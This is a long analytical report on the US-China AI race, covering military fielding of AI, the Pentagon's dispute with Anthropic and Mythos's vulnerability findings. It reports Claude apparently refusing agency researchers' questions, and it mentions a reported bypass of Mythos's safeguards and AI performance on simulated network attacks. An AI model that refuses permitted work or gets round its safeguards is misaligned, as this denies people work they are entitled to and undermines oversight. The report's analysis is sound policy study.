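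The lost sales to China seem to have cost Nvidia little so far. The investment bank Jefferies predicted that the November rule might cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the following year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, replied that so many other customers were waiting for chips that total revenue would not suffer. While that shortage lasts, Nvidia can sell the chips to other customers instead, so the controls don't leave it short of money for research.

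War on the Rocks raises a different objection, that distillation lets Chinese companies do without much of the computation that chip controls are meant to deny them. This is a reason to stop distillation as well as restrict chips, and American companies began to make distillation much harder in the autumn of 2026. If their defences hold, the coming year will test chip controls better than any previous year, because China will have both less rented compute and less to copy from American models.

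The two cases mostly concern different periods. Controls can add several months to the lag in 2027, while Chinese factories are still far behind. That advantage would disappear if China made enough good chips, but this will probably take many years if SMIC first has to develop its own version of the Dutch machines. A government has good reason to keep the controls if it expects AI to transform warfare before 2030, but it has more reason to worry about Huawei if it expects the competition to last decades.

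## How fast armed forces put AI into service

Chinese companies' AI models trail those of American companies by roughly half a year, but an army gains nothing from a model until it puts the model into service. The Cipher Brief, an American publication on national security, calls a lead of a few months effectively meaningless in military terms because armed forces take years to absorb AI.

This doesn't follow if both sides are equally slow. Suppose the leader takes *F*₁ months to field a new model. Its rival matches the model *L* months after its release and takes *F*₂ months to field its own version. The leader's head start in the field is then

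L + F₂ − F₁

| Lag in models | Leader's fielding time | Rival's fielding time | Head start in the field |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 24 months | 24 months | 6 months |
| 6 months | 12 months | 24 months | 18 months |
| 6 months | 24 months | 12 months | None: the rival is 6 months ahead |

The two sides' fielding times can easily differ by more than six months. If each side's time were equally likely to be anything from one to three years, a rival six months behind in models would field its model first about 28% of the time, and a rival two years behind never would. A short lead in models is therefore worth having, but a rival that fields its models faster can cancel it.

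### From a released model to a working capability

Before software can run on an American military network, an official has to accept the security risk by signing an authorisation to operate. This can take up to two years, Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov, so a model may be out of date when it reaches its users. Classified networks have stricter requirements. Microsoft took 18 months to make OpenAI's GPT-4 available on its cloud for top-secret work, according to Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026). That is three times as long as the present Chinese lag.

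Engineers then have to connect the model to older systems and to data scattered among offices that don't like to share it. In May 2021 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, told its branches to catalogue their data. In its AI strategy of January 2026, it was still telling them to hand the catalogues over, with a deadline of 30 days (Department of War, 2026).

Military AI is harder to test than a civilian product because an enemy will try to deceive it. Aaron Estes, a former defence and intelligence official, told The Cipher Brief that most AI programmes get stuck between the prototype and trusted use. Even a trusted system may change little until officers change how they work. If software can propose a target every minute but the staff who approve targets meet twice a day, strikes won't come any faster. Commanders have to rewrite procedures, retrain people and sometimes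 create new units.

Much military equipment also has to work without a network link, since an enemy will try to jam or cut the link. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or sensors. In March 2026, the US Army announced a project to develop AI for use when communications fail, but it is at an early stage. A model that runs aboard a drone also has to be small, so the country with the best large model may have little advantage in drone AI.

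How long armed forces take to field AI depends on whether fielding means first use or widespread use. The Pentagon set up Project Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video, and American troops in the Middle East were using its first algorithms by December. But it was 2024 before the Army gave the software company Palantir a $480 million contract to spread the Maven system. Another programme, Replicator, began in August 2023 and aimed to field thousands of cheap autonomous drones within two years, but it delivered only hundreds.

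### Why some armed forces adopt faster than others

In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that the spread of a military innovation depends on how much it costs and how much an organisation has to change to use it. Nuclear weapons were extremely expensive, but an air force could drop them from bombers with crews it already had. Aircraft carriers were expensive and also required navies to abandon the idea that battleships decided wars. Britain built the first carriers, but the United States and Japan did most to turn them into a navy's main striking force.

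A rich state can pay for a technology and still fail to reorganise its armed forces around it. To judge whether armed forces can change, Horowitz looks at how much they spend on experiments, how old they are, and whether they define their main task so narrowly that a new method looks like a threat.

Companies and their investors have already paid to develop the leading AI models, so an army can use one fairly cheaply. Giving officers a chatbot also requires little reorganisation. Horowitz's account therefore implies that office tools will spread quickly to many armed forces and give none of them a long advantage. Drone swarms, or software that helps run a battle, require new units and new habits of command, so they should spread more slowly. But a state that completes a difficult reorganisation may keep its advantage for longer, because rivals would have to reorganise too. Britain's radar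 advantage in 1940 was of this kind.

### The Pentagon's thirty-day target

In the January strategy, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth told his staff to have the newest AI models in use within 30 days of their public release. He also set up a monthly board that can waive any requirement not written into law, and gave officials seven days to justify refusing a data request from the Pentagon's AI office. Seven "pace-setting projects", in areas such as drone swarms and battle management, each had six months to show something to users.

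Slow updates can cancel out a lead in developing AI. Suppose American forces install models 18 months after release, while a rival's companies are six months behind American ones but its army installs their models within a month. The rival's officers would be using the equivalent of a seven-month-old American model, while the Americans would be using an 18-month-old one.

The Pentagon has met the target at least once. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to the public and the Pentagon on the same day, 19 May 2026, according to CNAS's *GenAI.mil and Three Implications for National Security's AI Era* (2026). Pentagon staff got access through GenAI.mil, an internal platform that launched 54 days after it was ordered. Joshua Marcuse, who wrote the essay, works for Google, which supplied the platform's first models.

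A supplier already on GenAI.mil can apparently update its model at once, but adding OpenAI and xAI took almost nine months. When the Pentagon launched the platform in December 2025, officials said that OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok would follow soon. In June 2026 OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would arrive in early July (Konkel and Kelley, 2026, *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in 'early July', OpenAI says*). Both products appeared on 31 August (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*).

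| US programme | Measured from | Measured to | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Public release | Release on GenAI.mil | Same day |
| GenAI.mil | Order to build it | Launch | 54 days |
| Project Maven | Creation | First use by troops | 8 months |
| ChatGPT on GenAI.mil | Announcement that it would follow "soon" | Availability | Almost 9 months |
| GPT-4 | Start of Microsoft's work on it | Availability on its top-secret cloud | 18 months |

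GenAI.mil handles sensitive but unclassified work. In May the Pentagon agreed with several companies to use their models on classified networks, but SOAA's *Despite Early Missteps, GenAI.mil Could Be a Force Multiplier* describes the approvals for those networks as still to come. The same-day release of Gemini is so far only weak evidence of how quickly the military can adopt the systems that would matter most in a war.

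The platform's popularity is weak evidence too. Marcuse says it has 1.7 million active users, but ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* gives about the same figure for everyone who has ever opened it. Users write job descriptions and draft reports to Congress with it, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon's AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. This work is useful but barely changes how the armed forces fight, so the speed of adoption fits Horowitz's account.

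Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", which is close to what critics of an AI race fear governments will conclude. The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *The US AI Acceleration Plan vs China's Diffusion Model* supports the strategy but suggests pairing each waiver with continuous testing, so that hidden faults don't build up and cause a failure at a critical moment. It also warns that pooling data gives spies more to steal, and that rapid updates could make the Pentagon depend on a few suppliers.

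### The dispute with Anthropic

The Pentagon was already in conflict with one of those suppliers, Anthropic. The company said in June 2024 that it was the first to put frontier models on classified American networks, and in July 2025 it won a contract worth up to $200 million, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. But Anthropic's terms barred using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans, while the January strategy required contracts to allow "any lawful use".

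On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept such a clause, and it refused two days later. On 3 March he formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that on 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. A Chinese company needs about the same time to match a new American model.

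The following months were confusing for those who had built work around Claude. In July the Air Force told contractors to remove Anthropic's products from software for weapons and control systems by 1 September. About a month later, contractors learned that they didn't have to do so immediately, according to Hindustan Times' *US AI arms race*, which draws on New York Times reporting. In late August a judge in California found Hegseth's action illegal (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*). But Hegseth had relied on two laws, and in September an appeals court in Washington upheld the exclusion under the other one. In November the government was still opposing a rehearing (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

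The Pentagon had reason to worry about relying on Claude. It showed the appeals court that the model had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected that a possible operation would breach its terms, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Officials feared that a refusal during combat could lead to deaths. But Anthropic had since resolved the refusals, and the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the model after delivery, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

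Seventeen former national security officials told the court that excluding Anthropic could deprive the government of advanced AI while it competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The loss would be limited because Google, OpenAI and xAI also make strong models. The Pentagon still used Anthropic's models to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed, and the NSA kept testing Mythos. By 20 November, however, Emil Michael was telling CNBC that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", according to Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

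Both sides may have had good reasons, but that would not remove the delay. A state whose companies have the best models gets a military lead only if it can agree with those companies on how to use the models.

### What the Chinese military buys

Chinese companies are less free to refuse their government. Under a policy called military-civil fusion, Beijing encourages civilian firms and universities to work for the armed forces. Public purchasing records show a slower process, although The Cipher Brief claims that China could put its technology sector to work for its military "tomorrow".

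*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the Chinese military awarded in 2023 and 2024. The researchers found the notices with keyword searches and language models, and checked a sample by hand. They then looked up the owners and histories of the 338 organisations that had won at least two contracts.

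Almost three-quarters of the 338 suppliers were companies that reported no state ownership, and two-thirds of those companies were founded after 2010. Companies without reported state ownership won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned firms or research institutions. But the established suppliers won the larger contracts. State-owned firms' contracts averaged about $747,000, compared with $170,000 for private firms, and 11 of the 15 most successful suppliers were state-owned firms or research institutions with defence ties.

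The number of Chinese notices rose by 20% between the last eight months of 2023 and the same months of 2024. The 2,090 notices that gave a price totaled only $535.5 million, and Anthropic's contract alone could have been worth more than a third of that. The comparison is rough because the Chinese total leaves out all secret contracts, which probably include the most important ones.

Small contracts can also be a sign of a sound approach. Many of the Chinese military's requests to suppliers set short deadlines that allow cheap, rapid tests, according to The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI*. Horowitz would count a willingness to experiment as a strength. CSET's *China's Military AI Wish List* describes requests ranging from facial recognition to deepfakes and ways of countering American satellites. But a contract notice shows only what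 the military wanted, not whether the product worked or whether any unit now uses it.

The Pentagon judged in its December 2025 annual report on Chinese military power that China had narrowed the gap with the United States in language models. That, too, is evidence about companies rather than armed forces. The Chinese military's own press has complained for years of the "five incapables", officers who can't judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle surprises. AI might help such officers, but they would also struggle to notice when it was wrong.

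Corruption has disrupted the Chinese military, which has to put AI into service. Li Shangfu, who ran the department that buys the military's equipment before he became defence minister, lost his post in 2023, and the Communist Party later expelled him for bribery. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the country's most senior general. These cases may make officials slow to sign contracts with unfamiliar companies.

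China's military networks also have weaknesses, and a 2021 CSET study suggested that its armed forces might compensate by building AI into the weapons themselves. China has little combat data of its own because it has not fought a major war since 1979. Hegseth's strategy counts two decades of such data as an American advantage. But much of that data comes from fighting insurgents who had no air force, so it may be a poor guide to a war with China.

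### Combat drones

Drones are the clearest case in which American officials thought China was ahead. At a parade in Beijing in September 2025, China displayed several drone models designed to fly into battle alongside fighter jets. Pentagon officials concluded that the American programme for such aircraft was behind, according to Frenkel, Mozur and Satarian in *US, China race to build AI weapons*. The officials pressed American companies to speed up, and in March 2026 the defence company Anduril began making similar drones in Ohio, three months ahead of schedule.

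Anduril took almost two years to reach production after the US Air Force chose its design in April 2024, even though it finished ahead of schedule. Most of that time went into building the aircraft and a factory. A better language model would have made little difference, so the United States could be months ahead in frontier models while behind in this kind of drone.

The judgement about China is uncertain. A drone on parade may not be ready for combat, and officials who want more money have a reason to describe a rival as ahead. Frenkel and colleagues write that nobody knows which country leads in autonomous weapons overall, because many programmes are still in development and their budgets are secret. American officials told them that China was developing ways for dozens of drones to coordinate an attack without human input, but developing such a system is an earlier step than fielding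 it.

### Whose advantage slow fielding reduces

A lead in military AI is shorter when the leader is slow to field its systems and longer when the follower is slow. Both sides have delays, so the net effect depends on which is slower. American delays are fairly well documented, but Chinese delays are mostly unknown because Beijing doesn't publish when a unit starts to rely on a system. The available evidence doesn't show that China is generally faster, though it may have been faster to field combat drones.

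A leader's delay also gives its rival time to prepare. China's military can read Hegseth's strategy and start reorganising before Chinese companies have matched the American models. The United States responded to the Beijing parade in the same way. By the time a new weapon is in service, the rival may have a countermeasure or a weapon of its own.

Weapons that need new factories and new units take years to field, so a six-month lead in AI models matters much less than organisation and production, where an American lead is much less certain. A tool that needs only a computer and a trained operator can enter service within weeks of its release, so nearly all of a six-month lead in models carries over into use.

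## What a few months' lead is worth in cyber defence

Defenders can start using a model within weeks to find software flaws, and the flaws they repair stay repaired after rivals catch up. Cyber defence is therefore the clearest test so far of whether a few months' lead can reduce a danger permanently. Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 was a large trial of the idea.

### Who got Mythos and what they repaired

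On 7 April Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, through which Microsoft, Google, Apple, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and others would use its Mythos model to look for flaws in important software. About 50 organisations had access at first. In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). The company did not release the model to the public because nobody, including Anthropic, had safeguards strong enough to prevent misuse.

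Mythos had found thousands of serious flaws before the launch, and 99% of them were still unfixed, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. Organisations that control their own code then worked quickly. Mozilla, for example, found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser. By 22 May the partners had together found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's progress report, *Project Glasswing* (2026). But outsiders can't count the partners' repairs because, according to Cornelißen's *Glasswing* (2026), companies such as Microsoft and Cisco fix their own products without listing the fixes in Anthropic's public register.

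The register covers open-source software (code that anyone can inspect and reuse) that Anthropic searched itself. A message on a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2026) preserves the May counts of reports and patches, and Anthropic (2026) published the November counts.

| Open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
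| Known patches | 97 | 629 |

Between those dates the maintainers, the people who look after the software, received six to seven new reports for every patch they released. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, about 60% of those early reports had no known patch more than five months later. Some of these reports probably never needed a patch, because Anthropic had sent most of them without checking them.

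VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) gives a lower figure of 217 flaws marked as fixed, only 15 more than in early September. Cornelißen explains that the 629 are all the reported flaws for which maintainers have released a fix, whether or not they replied to the report, while VulnCheck counts only those the register lists as fixed. The larger number is therefore the better measure of how much safer the software has become. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and has a commercial reason to criticise a competitor's results, but its concern about the burden on maintainers is reasonable. The team behind curl, a widely used program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports, rated six as minor and had yet to judge the other nine.

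The main limit on fixing flaws is the number of people available to report and patch them. Outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws by November, but only 1,862 of the flaws they checked had gone to maintainers, and Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report all the rest. A spy who stole that backlog could use it without having anything like Mythos. Maintainers are also scarce: 11 of 23 critical open-source projects have only one or two, according to Tom's Hardware's *Modern software is built on the backs of low-paid maintainers*. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now gets about 70 security messages a month, up from about nine. In July the US government started a programme called Gold Eagle to collect reports of flaws and speed up patching.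 In August Anthropic offered $35 million in credits for work on open-source security.

### How far open-weight models trail on hacking tasks

Anthropic didn't have this capability to itself for long. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made a similar jump in the same month, according to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* OpenAI can monitor its users and block them, but nobody can do that once a model's weights are public. Defenders' time to prepare therefore runs out when an open-weight model catches up.

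AISI's estimate of a four-to-seven-month lag, published in July, comes from two kinds of test. The first was a set of 70 short tasks at four levels of difficulty, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as the best closed models from February, and DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model five months older. The second was a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model from the previous November. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than a model seven months older, so its lag was more than seven months. AISI's upper figure of seven months therefore applies only to GLM-5.2, the better of the two Chinese models. In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months.

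AISI trusts the simulated attacks less than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. The simulated networks also have no defenders watching for intruders, so finishing an attack there doesn't show that a model could break into a well-guarded network. AISI didn't make a special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so they may be slightly more capable than their results suggest. It also warns that the estimate can't be used to predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jump that Mythos and GPT-5.5 made in April. Defenders need to know this most, because they are now repairing the flaws that Mythos can find.

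AISI and its American counterpart CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it scored 32% on a test of exploiting known browser flaws, compared with 76% for the leading American models. On the simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, while the strongest closed models did so six or seven times. An attacker may need only one success, and at a one-in-ten success rate, ten attempts would have about a 65% chance of producing at least one, though failures on a real network might alert somebody. The institutes did not estimate a lead in months from these scores. By the autumn, however, GLM-5.3 had nearly matched Mythos at developing working attacks in Anthropic's own tests, so the lead in that skill lasted about half a year.

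### What defenders can repair in that time

A flaw is dangerous until someone has checked the report, a maintainer has written a patch and every organisation using the software has installed it. Maintainers write patches fairly quickly, taking two weeks on average for serious flaws that Mythos had found, according to Anthropic. Organisations take much longer. Business Standard's *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* cites a report by IBM and Red Hat in which serious flaws in applications took an average of 55 days to fix, and half of the flaws in third-party components were still there after 358 days.

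Neither figure covers industrial systems or military networks, so the table below uses invented schedules for a power station that can install updates only during a yearly shutdown and a military system that gets new software every two years. It assumes that people discover flaws evenly through the year, and that a constant share of the remaining unrepaired applications and components gets repaired each day. For example, the share of components repaired after *t* days is 1 − 2^(−t/358).

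| Software | Repaired within 4 months | Repaired within 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Applications (55 days on average) | 89% | 98% |
| Third-party components (358-day half-life) | 21% | 34% |
| Power station, yearly updates (invented) | 33% | 58% |
| Military system, two-yearly updates (invented) | 17% | 29% |

A lead of four to seven months is thus long enough to repair most serious flaws in ordinary applications, but not most flaws in components. The same is true of military systems if they follow anything like the schedule assumed here. These figures overstate how much would be repaired, because they are based on defenders spending the whole lead installing patches. If finding the flaws, checking them and writing the patches took the first six weeks, the share of component flaws repaired within four months would fall from 21% to 14%.

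Releasing a patch can even make organisations that are slow to install it less safe for a while. By convention, researchers publish the details of a flaw about 45 days after a patch is available, or 90 days after discovery if there is no patch. If unrepaired component flaws have a half-life of 358 days, organisations would have repaired only about 8% of them after 45 days. The rest would be exposed to any competent attacker who read the published details, months before a rival had a model like Mythos.

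Installing patches faster would help more than a slightly longer lead. Extending the lead from four months to seven raises the share of component flaws repaired from 21% to 34%. If owners patched twice as fast, the share repaired in four months would be 38%. Chip controls that added three months to China's lag would therefore do less for these systems than doubling the speed of patching, which also helps against criminals and doesn't alarm China.

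Some defences don't depend on patches. Anthropic recommends safer default settings, a second proof of identity at login, and thorough records of network activity, all of which security agencies already advise. A power station that can't update its equipment for a year could use the lead to put these defences in place, which is close to what Toner means by an adaptation buffer.

### Why the same lead serves attack

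American intelligence agencies have tested Mythos on their own classified systems. In June an unnamed official told the Associated Press that it had found flaws within hours, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos found flaws in classified US systems during a government test* (2026). Senator Mark Warner had said that the head of the NSA told him Mythos "broke into almost all of our classified systems" in hours. The official didn't confirm this, and SecurityWeek's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Found Vulnerabilities in Classified US Government Systems* stresses that finding a flaw within hours doesn't mean exploiting it within hours. Either way, the test gave the agencies a repair list that rivals probably didn't have.

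The NSA is also looking for weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks, according to Hindustan Times, which relays the New York Times. It wants to know whether Mythos could get into highly protected ones. TechSpot's *Anthropic is blacklisted by the Pentagon and being used by the NSA*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic has placed about six engineers at the agency, but that it isn't clear whether the NSA has used the model in a live operation. The NSA would not confirm or deny the report.

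According to eWeek's *NSA Tests Anthropic’s Mythos Model on Microsoft Security Flaws*, the NSA has also tried Mythos on Microsoft products. Governments all over the world use these products. If the agency finds a flaw, it can tell Microsoft, which will protect American and Chinese users alike, or it can keep the flaw secret for spying and leave American users exposed. While only the United States and its companies have such a tool, secrecy seems less risky, because a rival is less likely to find the same flaw. The lead therefore makes it more tempting to save flaws for attack, even though repairing them would make the lead's benefits last.

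The lead also gives American agencies a reason to exploit flaws in Chinese networks quickly, because a flaw loses its value once China has a similar model and finds it. An agency that breaks in during the lead may keep its access after the lead ends. Chinese officials know how useful such access can be, because Chinese hackers have already penetrated American communications and infrastructure networks in the Volt Typhoon and Salt Typhoon campaigns.

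Those officials can't tell from outside whether American agencies are repairing flaws or collecting them. A cautious planner would assume both and worry most about any network that carries orders to nuclear forces. He might disconnect important systems, push Chinese companies to build their own equivalent of Mythos sooner, or break into American networks to have something to threaten in return. Americans reason similarly. TechSpot reports the argument that an early advantage is important because adversaries are probably using AI for hacking too. A former senior official told the New York Times that giving up Mythos would be like "unilateral disarmament".

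Companies can partly separate defensive uses of a model from offensive ones. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) described a service that scans a customer's own code with the successor to Mythos Preview. The customer receives a list of flaws and suggested patches but can't instruct the model directly. This makes it much harder for a customer to use the model for attacks, but it doesn't restrain an intelligence agency with direct access. Patches for open-source software would reassure China more, because Chinese organisations can install them too.

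The US government also chose to give up some of its lead. On 12 June, after a dispute over a reported way around the models' safeguards, it forced Anthropic to disable Mythos worldwide. The New York Times reported that the NSA lost access during the dispute, according to The Standard's *Anthropics Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems AP reports*. The agency was testing the model again later in the summer. The lead is about six months, so each month without the model uses up about a sixth of it.

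### Whether AI will favour defenders in the long run

Anthropic hopes that its programme will lead to "a permanent advantage for defenders". Developers can search their software for flaws before anyone else sees it, and delay its release until they have fixed what they find. AI can also help them rewrite old software in languages that prevent whole classes of error. If a piece of software contains a limited number of flaws and its owners find them first, attackers will eventually run out of flaws to exploit. The danger would then be greatest during the transition, and a lead that covered it would reduce the total risk.

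There are also reasons to expect attackers to keep benefiting from AI. It has removed much of the skill advantage that state hackers had over everyone else, according to *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* (Otto, 2026). One group that Anthropic says it disrupted was made up of Chinese undergraduates developing attack tools. Defenders have to close every flaw because an attacker needs only one, and programmers write new code every day. Some attacks don't need a software flaw. In one case Anthropic describes, a criminal took over a bank customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get $1.5 million transferred. Mythos helped stop the payment, so AI can help against deception too, but no patch would have prevented the attempt.

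The best evidence would show whether flaws are running out. Suppose two teams search the same program independently and each finds 100 flaws. If 50 are the same, the program probably has about 200 that such teams can find. If only two are the same, it has about 5,000. In Anthropic's register, the number of flaws marked as duplicates rose from two in early September to more than 1,600 in November. VulnCheck criticises the project for this, because it means that reports waited until someone else found the same flaw. But one would also expect this much overlap if the supply of flaws were limited. However, real searches aren't fully independent. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, complained in May that researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws to his project, and those tools may all be missing the same flaws.

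Mozilla found more than ten times as many flaws in Firefox with Mythos as it had found in an earlier version with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out only two months before Mythos. This is a reason to think that new models will keep finding many flaws that earlier ones missed. Defenders are winning if the next few models find fewer and fewer new flaws in the same code. If each model instead uncovers another large batch, defenders will need a new head start every time, and will be safe only where they finish repairs before rivals get the same model.

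The record of attacks so far is inconclusive. VulnCheck has traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and knows of only two that attackers have used. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but it could also mean that the patches came in time. The count of two may also be too low, because a government that was quietly using one of the other flaws would try to keep VulnCheck from finding out.

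A few months' lead is probably worth more for some systems than for others, and armed forces depend on both kinds. When one company controls the code, as with a browser or a cloud service, it can send out fixes automatically, so a few months may well be enough to protect the system through the most dangerous period. For neglected components and equipment whose owners rarely update it, the same lead mostly postpones the danger.

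## Whether AI could make missile defence work against a nuclear power

Building a defence against nuclear missiles takes much longer than updating software, because a country has to build rockets, radars and satellites and make them work together. The American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025) reports that the United States has spent more than $400 billion on the problem since 1957 and still has no system that has proved effective against a realistic attack with intercontinental missiles. The study considers only an attack by North Korea, with one missile or ten. Russia and China could fire far more missiles, and more sophisticated ones.

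### How an interception works

A missile from North Korea would take about 40 minutes to reach Boston. Its engines burn for the first three to five minutes, and satellites can detect the bright exhaust. An interceptor that hits the missile during this boost phase stops it before it can release any warheads or decoys. But the interceptor has to take off less than a minute after sensors detect the launch, usually from within about 500 km of where it will hit the missile. Ships and aircraft outside Russia or China can't get that close to missiles deep inland, so only interceptors in orbit could reach them.

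Once the engines stop, the missile releases its warheads, which coast through space for 20 to 30 minutes. The only American system that defends the whole country has 44 interceptors in Alaska and California and tries to hit the warheads while they are in space. Radars track the objects and computers predict their paths. A rocket then releases a "kill vehicle" about 1.4 metres long, which looks for the warhead with an infrared sensor and steers into it. The kill vehicle first sees the objects as points of light about a minute before the collision, and can't make out their shapes until the last few seconds.

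The last chance to intercept a warhead comes when it re-enters the atmosphere, less than a minute before it explodes. Air slows light objects more than heavy ones, which exposes most decoys, but only in about the final ten seconds. An interceptor has to start near the target to arrive in time, so each battery can protect only a city or a base.

Decoys work well in space because, with no air to slow it, a balloon follows the same path as a warhead. An attacker can release metal-coated balloons that look like warheads to radar and infrared sensors, or put the warhead inside a balloon so that it looks like the decoys. The attacker can also blind the radars by exploding a warhead early. A one-megaton explosion at an altitude of 400 km would create a cloud of charged gas more than 400 km wide, and the long-range radars that the American system relies on couldn't track objects behind it.

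The American interceptors hit their targets in 11 of 20 tests between 1999 and 2024. Those tests were easier than a war would be. In every success, the sun lit the target brightly against a dark background, and any decoys looked much brighter or dimmer than the warhead. The system has never faced several missiles at once.

### Why two good shots may not be enough

Suppose an attacker sends 300 warheads and the defender fires two interceptors at each, 600 in all, with a 90% chance of success per shot. The chance that both miss is 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, so about three warheads get through. Even with a defence this good, the chance of stopping every warhead is only about 5%.

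If each warhead travels with ten decoys that the defender can't distinguish from it, there are 3,300 objects to shoot at, and firing twice at each takes 6,600 interceptors. A defender with only 600 interceptors could fire once at 600 of the objects, and about 251 warheads would get through.

The 1% figure assumes that a first miss doesn't make a second more likely. But a balloon that fools one kill vehicle will probably fool the next, since both have the same sensor and software. If the second shot failed whenever the first did, 30 warheads would get through instead of three. A hidden design flaw might make every interceptor fail on the same day, letting all 300 through.

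A 90% success rate is also optimistic, since American interceptors have succeeded in 55% of their tests. At that rate, firing two independent shots at each of the 300 warheads would let about 61 through. The United States plans to fire four or five interceptors at each object, so its present 44 could engage about ten objects, including decoys.

To be 95% confident that an interceptor works at least 90% of the time, engineers would need 29 successes in a row. Each test costs $200 million to $300 million, so the series would cost roughly $6 billion to $9 billion. It would take 36 years at the pace of the past 25 years, though a government in a hurry could test much faster.

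### Which steps AI could improve

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that AI could improve missile defence by predicting a missile's path more accurately, combining data from many sensors to pick out the real warheads, and perhaps helping to design lighter, more manoeuvrable interceptors.

AI would probably help most by recognising decoys better. If it correctly dismissed nine-tenths of the 3,000 decoys in the example, the defender would need about 1,200 interceptors instead of 6,600. But if it also mistook 5% of the warheads for decoys, the defender would not fire at 15 warheads and would lose up to 15 more cities as a result. About three other warheads would get past the interceptors.

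An AI also has to learn what enemy decoys look like, and Winter-Levy points out that a rival could hide its decoys or stage misleading missile tests to spoil the training data. However intelligent or well trained it is, an AI can't tell a warhead in a balloon from an empty balloon if both have the same temperature, radar reflection and motion, because the sensors receive no information that distinguishes them.

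AI could also speed up the decision to fire. The American Physical Society estimates that a defence in orbit would need about 36,000 interceptors to counter ten fast-burning North Korean missiles if commanders took 30 seconds to decide whether to fire. If the system fired almost automatically, it would need 16,000. An AI that decided instantly could therefore cut the fleet by more than half. But it would fire weapons over or near other nuclear powers without human approval, and it might mistake a satellite launch for an attack.

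### Pimpale's case for cheap interceptors

Missile defence has usually cost more than the missiles it is meant to stop. Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, argued in June 2026 that AI could change this. His argument uses the cost-exchange ratio, the amount a defender must spend to offset each dollar the attacker spends. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, the attacker can bankrupt the defender by building more missiles. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 while the missile still costs $1 million, the defender can afford to keep building interceptors.

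The price in this example falls a hundredfold, but Pimpale forecasts that AI could cut the cost of military hardware by "an order of magnitude", or tenfold. A tenfold cut would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile, and the defender also has to fire more than once and shoot at decoys. The table shows the cost of countering one $1 million missile that carries a single warhead, if the defender fires two shots at each warhead or decoy.

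| Price of an interceptor | No decoys | Ten indistinguishable decoys |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million | $20 million | $220 million |
| $1 million, after a tenfold cut | $2 million | $22 million |
| $100,000, after a hundredfold cut | $200,000 | $2.2 million |

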